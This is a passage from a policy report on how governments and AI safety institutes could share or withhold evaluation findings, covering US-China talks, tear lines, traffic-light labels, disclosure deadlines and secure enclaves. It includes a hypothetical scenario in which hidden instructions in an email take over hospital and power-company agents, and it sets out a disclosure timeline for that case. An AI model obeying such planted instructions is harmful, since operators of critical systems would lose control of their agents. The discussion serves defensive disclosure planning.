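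So the model gives a reason not to tell China how capable American systems are, but it gives no reason to withhold a remedy. Britain and the United States have already published a good deal about capability, including how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at building attacks on Chrome. In the model, a wide gap like that is less dangerous than a narrow one. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, and the model implies that knowledge of capability increases the danger when a race is close.

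### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the announcement with the statement Beijing issued the next day. The two nearly match, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and the next exchange is due "by" November in one and "in" November in the other.

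Neither government explained which incidents would qualify or what each would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Specialists who spoke to VOA disagreed about what the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to cover agents that access websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, thought it would be for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude many of the accidents of 2026, including some that gave useful warning.

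Triolo also noted that each government needs its own companies to report serious incidents before it can pass anything on. He thought the channel's technical staff might work in existing AI safety institutions. The US centre would be an obvious candidate, but its small staff would then have to warn Beijing as well as test models. If a warning relied on a British finding, the third-party rule would require Britain's consent, and an AI agent could reach a Chinese hospital before Britain gave it.

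In the second week of November, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. By Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, warnings are an easier kind of cooperation, while sharing test methods is a harder kind unless the two governments begin with subjects such as false content. Common tests would also give each side more exact knowledge of the other's progress, the kind of knowledge that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

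According to VOA, the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, and senior officials relied on contacting one another directly. On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips the same day. Mao's complaint about ideology is weak, since the signatories include two Gulf monarchies as well as democracies. She had a fairer point about exclusivity, although the State Department had said in 2025 that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate anyone.

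Trump and Xi met three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. A spoken agreement would not be enough for an incident channel, whose staff would need a written list of what to report and how quickly.

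## Partial disclosure: delay, redaction and tiers of access

American intelligence agencies have written rules, with time limits, for warning people who may not read a secret report. They use the tear line, which divides a report into a secret part and a summary that more people may see. AI institutes could also write such summaries, publish a result later, or give different readers different amounts of it. These arrangements fall between full publication and sharing only within a closed group, and most of them have long been used outside AI.

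### Tear lines

*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, normally requires authors to issue a tear line with any report that contains threat information and carries the ORCON marking. The tear line is a summary that leaves out sources and methods, but its facts and judgments must agree with the original.

An agency that needs a summary can ask for one and suggest the wording. The originator generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the requesting agency can appeal to the head of the originating agency and eventually to the Director of National Intelligence.

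UK AISI did something similar when it published Mythos Preview's scores without the transcripts. The Five Eyes' joint guidance is also a public summary, though a looser one. But the published agreements between institutes give no one the right to request a summary or appeal a refusal.

The directive lets agencies leave out anything a foreign government supplied under restrictions, so a British finding could be missing from an American summary even if it was the most important finding. For raw reports of threats inside the United States, the author must also say how credible the source is. An institute could likewise say whether one tester saw a jailbreak work once or a second institute reproduced it.

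### The Traffic Light Protocol

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share a cyber security notice. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it and released the current version in August 2022, according to CISA (2023). Governments also use the labels, as the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) and the Serbian Office for IT and eGovernment's *TLP (Traffic Light Protocol)* show. The protocol wasn't written for AI institutes, so the last column of the table below is only a suggestion.

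| Label | Who may have the information | A safety result it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The text of a working jailbreak, for the developer's engineers |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The transcript of an attack, for an allied institute |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Advice on protecting a hospital's AI agents |
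| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of a new type of attack, for security teams |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A model's overall scores |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* counts the people a national security team serves as its clients. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could therefore pass an AMBER notice to a power company without asking the institute that wrote it. Under originator control, the Centre would have to request permission and wait. But the labels depend on recipients respecting them, and Microsoft's programme had leaks even though its members had signed agreements.

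### Deadlines for repair

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw and publishes the details after a fixed time, even if the maker has not repaired it. The best-known limit is the 90 days used by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If the maker releases a repair in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

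A disclosure deadline matters because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has less reason to fix it quickly. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on such flaws as voluntary, and the three do not seem to have announced a date by which the institute would publish a flaw that remained unfixed.

### Withheld questions and sealed computers

An institute can publish a score while keeping the test questions private. In July 2026 NIST opened a testbed that works this way, in a different division of NIST from the US centre. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), one group of participants supplies private datasets with a task to perform on them, and another supplies models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each eligible model's name, score and margin of error.

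The testbed began with three tests and results from a single model, but NIST hopes to run hundreds. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks are much less sensitive than hacking or weapons. That may be why NIST could plan a public table of named models a month after officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments.

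*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends withholding test questions to reduce contamination, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Withholding works less well if a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. The same guidance warns evaluators against a similar mistake, adjusting a test's settings on the questions they will use for the final score.

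NIST's method requires a developer to submit its model, which a company with a valuable closed model may refuse to do. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* describes an alternative in which a researcher proposes questions remotely and the model's owner approves them. The test can then run on the owner's machines, and only the agreed results leave. But the owner sees the questions, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that a good arrangement has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's.

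A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer's hardware whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. Each side first supplied a fake version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Both sides then checked and signed the code. The enclave received the encrypted model and questions, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

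The process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. People spent the rest of the time on a shared call, agreeing on what to run. The trial used five rows of public biology questions and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, so neither side risked revealing secrets.

Google DeepMind ran a more serious test in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute and other partners tested a Gemini model with confidential questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is far from Google's strongest. The test ran on Google's cloud service, so outsiders have to trust the hardware and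 the checks on it.

The US centre has shown interest too, signing a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason data or tests might have to stay confidential.

Allied institutes could use enclaves with one another. Canada's institute, for example, could run UK AISI's private questions on a model without receiving a copy of the questions that might leak. This would be harder for tests of agents, which need a simulated network, and neither trial attempted such a test. Secrecy on both sides also has a drawback, since a developer that never sees the questions can't point out errors in them.

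### Ranking members or ranking information

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the network's first meeting, proposed three tiers of membership. Core members, with established institutes and strong cyber security, would vote and have access to everything the network shared. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would see selected material and join working groups but not vote. Other governments, universities and companies could take part in particular projects as observers.

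They wanted the network to grow without losing the ability to do advanced work, and pointed out that other organizations, such as the World Trade Organization, also have tiers. A lower tier would also let the United States work with China, or with particular Chinese scientists, on some subjects without including China in all of them.

Under Adan and colleagues' recommendations, even core members would not have received everything. They advised against sharing access to unreleased models across the network, because companies would probably prefer to deal with institutes one at a time and the network had no means of making them comply. They also thought methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence.

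Thurnherr proposed tiers for the information rather than for the members. An official would ask whether a result contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share the result with the network. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Unclear cases would need a separate decision.

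Some results would move between categories over time. The findings of a pre-deployment test are among the most restricted until the developer releases the model, after which Thurnherr would consider sharing them case by case. Definitions of an AI incident and advice on building an institute could go to every member immediately.

The network does not seem to have adopted either scheme. When NIST and UK AISI described its work in early 2026, they listed the ten members without ranking them, and the members still regarded what to share as an open question. The guidance the members published in July doesn't cover tests of safeguards, which produce many of the results that most need a rule. Britain's role as coordinator for 2026 comes closest to the proposal by Adan and colleagues, which also included a small secretariat with permanent places for Britain and the United States.

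### A serious flaw, from day 0 to day 90

Suppose UK AISI discovers that hidden instructions in an email can take over agents built on a popular closed model from an American company. Hospitals and power companies use these agents. The institute could combine a deadline, tear lines and the traffic light labels as follows.

| Day | Developer | Allied institutes | Operators of critical systems | Public |
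|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The full report, with transcripts and steps to reproduce the attack (RED) | The US centre gets the full report; the others get a summary without the method | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 | Results of trying the attack on other companies' models; those companies get their own reports | An updated summary | If there is no repair yet, advice to make a person approve anything an agent does in response to outside email (AMBER) | Nothing |
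| 30 | Results of attacking the repaired model | The method, so that they can test the repair in other languages (AMBER+STRICT) | Notice of the repair, and signs of an earlier attack to look for | A short notice that the developer has repaired a serious flaw |
| 90 | An advance copy of the public report, a few days earlier | The same advance copy | The public report | The model's name, the type of flaw, how often the attack worked before and after the repair, and the dates |

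The developer gets the method first because only it can repair the model. The US centre might help to test the repair, but most other institutes could do little with the method in the first month. If each institute has a 3 per cent chance of leaking a result in a year, sharing the method with ten of them for those 30 days creates a 2.5 per cent risk of a leak, compared with 0.5 per cent for two. The difference is small, so an institute with a useful specialist should get the method sooner.

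Operators wait a week because a notice about email agents would give thousands of people a hint about the flaw. They would not need the interim advice if the developer worked as fast as OpenAI did on ChatGPT Agent. If attackers began using the flaw on day 3, the institute should warn operators and the public within 24 hours, because the attackers would already have the method.

If the developer hasn't fixed the model by day 90, the institute could name the model and explain how to use it more safely, without publishing the text of the attack. That would put less pressure on the developer than full disclosure, but customers could still switch to another model. The text should also stay secret if the attack still works on models that people have downloaded.

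With an open-weight model, the institute couldn't warn every user privately, so it would have to publish protective advice within days.

### Checking, deadlines and permanent secrecy

Redaction can remove the details a reader needs to check a result. If the British and American institutes had released only the summary of their o1 report, as a tear line, no outside reader could have spotted the report's inconsistent hacking score.

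A second institute could read the full version and state publicly whether the summary is fair. This would catch a wrong number, but perhaps not a fault in a test that both institutes use. The network's July guidance also advises evaluators to keep complete logs, which would let a new reader check the work later. For questions with fixed answers, an enclave could let an outside university rerun a secret test on a new model, though the university could not judge whether the questions were good.

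Disclosure deadlines work best for flaws that someone can repair. If an institute finds that a model can help an amateur recover a dangerous virus, the developer can add safeguards, but it can't remove that knowledge from copies people have already downloaded. Publishing a working protocol when a 90-day deadline expires would help attackers.

For a lasting capability, the institute could publish the general finding early and set a date to review the rest, perhaps when downloadable models have the same capability. Some material, such as test questions about pathogens, should probably have no publication date.

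Tiers can also make secrecy permanent, because nobody is penalised for leaving a result in a restricted tier. Officials had linked the US centre's halt in publishing to carrying out a single order, but the halt lasted into November. Members' ranks can become permanent too, since an associate that never sees the private tests may struggle to gain the expertise it needs to become a core member.

Governments could reverse the default, so that a result moves to a wider tier on a fixed date unless a named official explains in writing why it should not. The tear-line directive already requires reasons and allows appeals, but only agencies can use these procedures. If institutes also published how many results they withheld each year and for how long, legislators would know what to ask about, although they could not tell from the figures whether the reasons were good.
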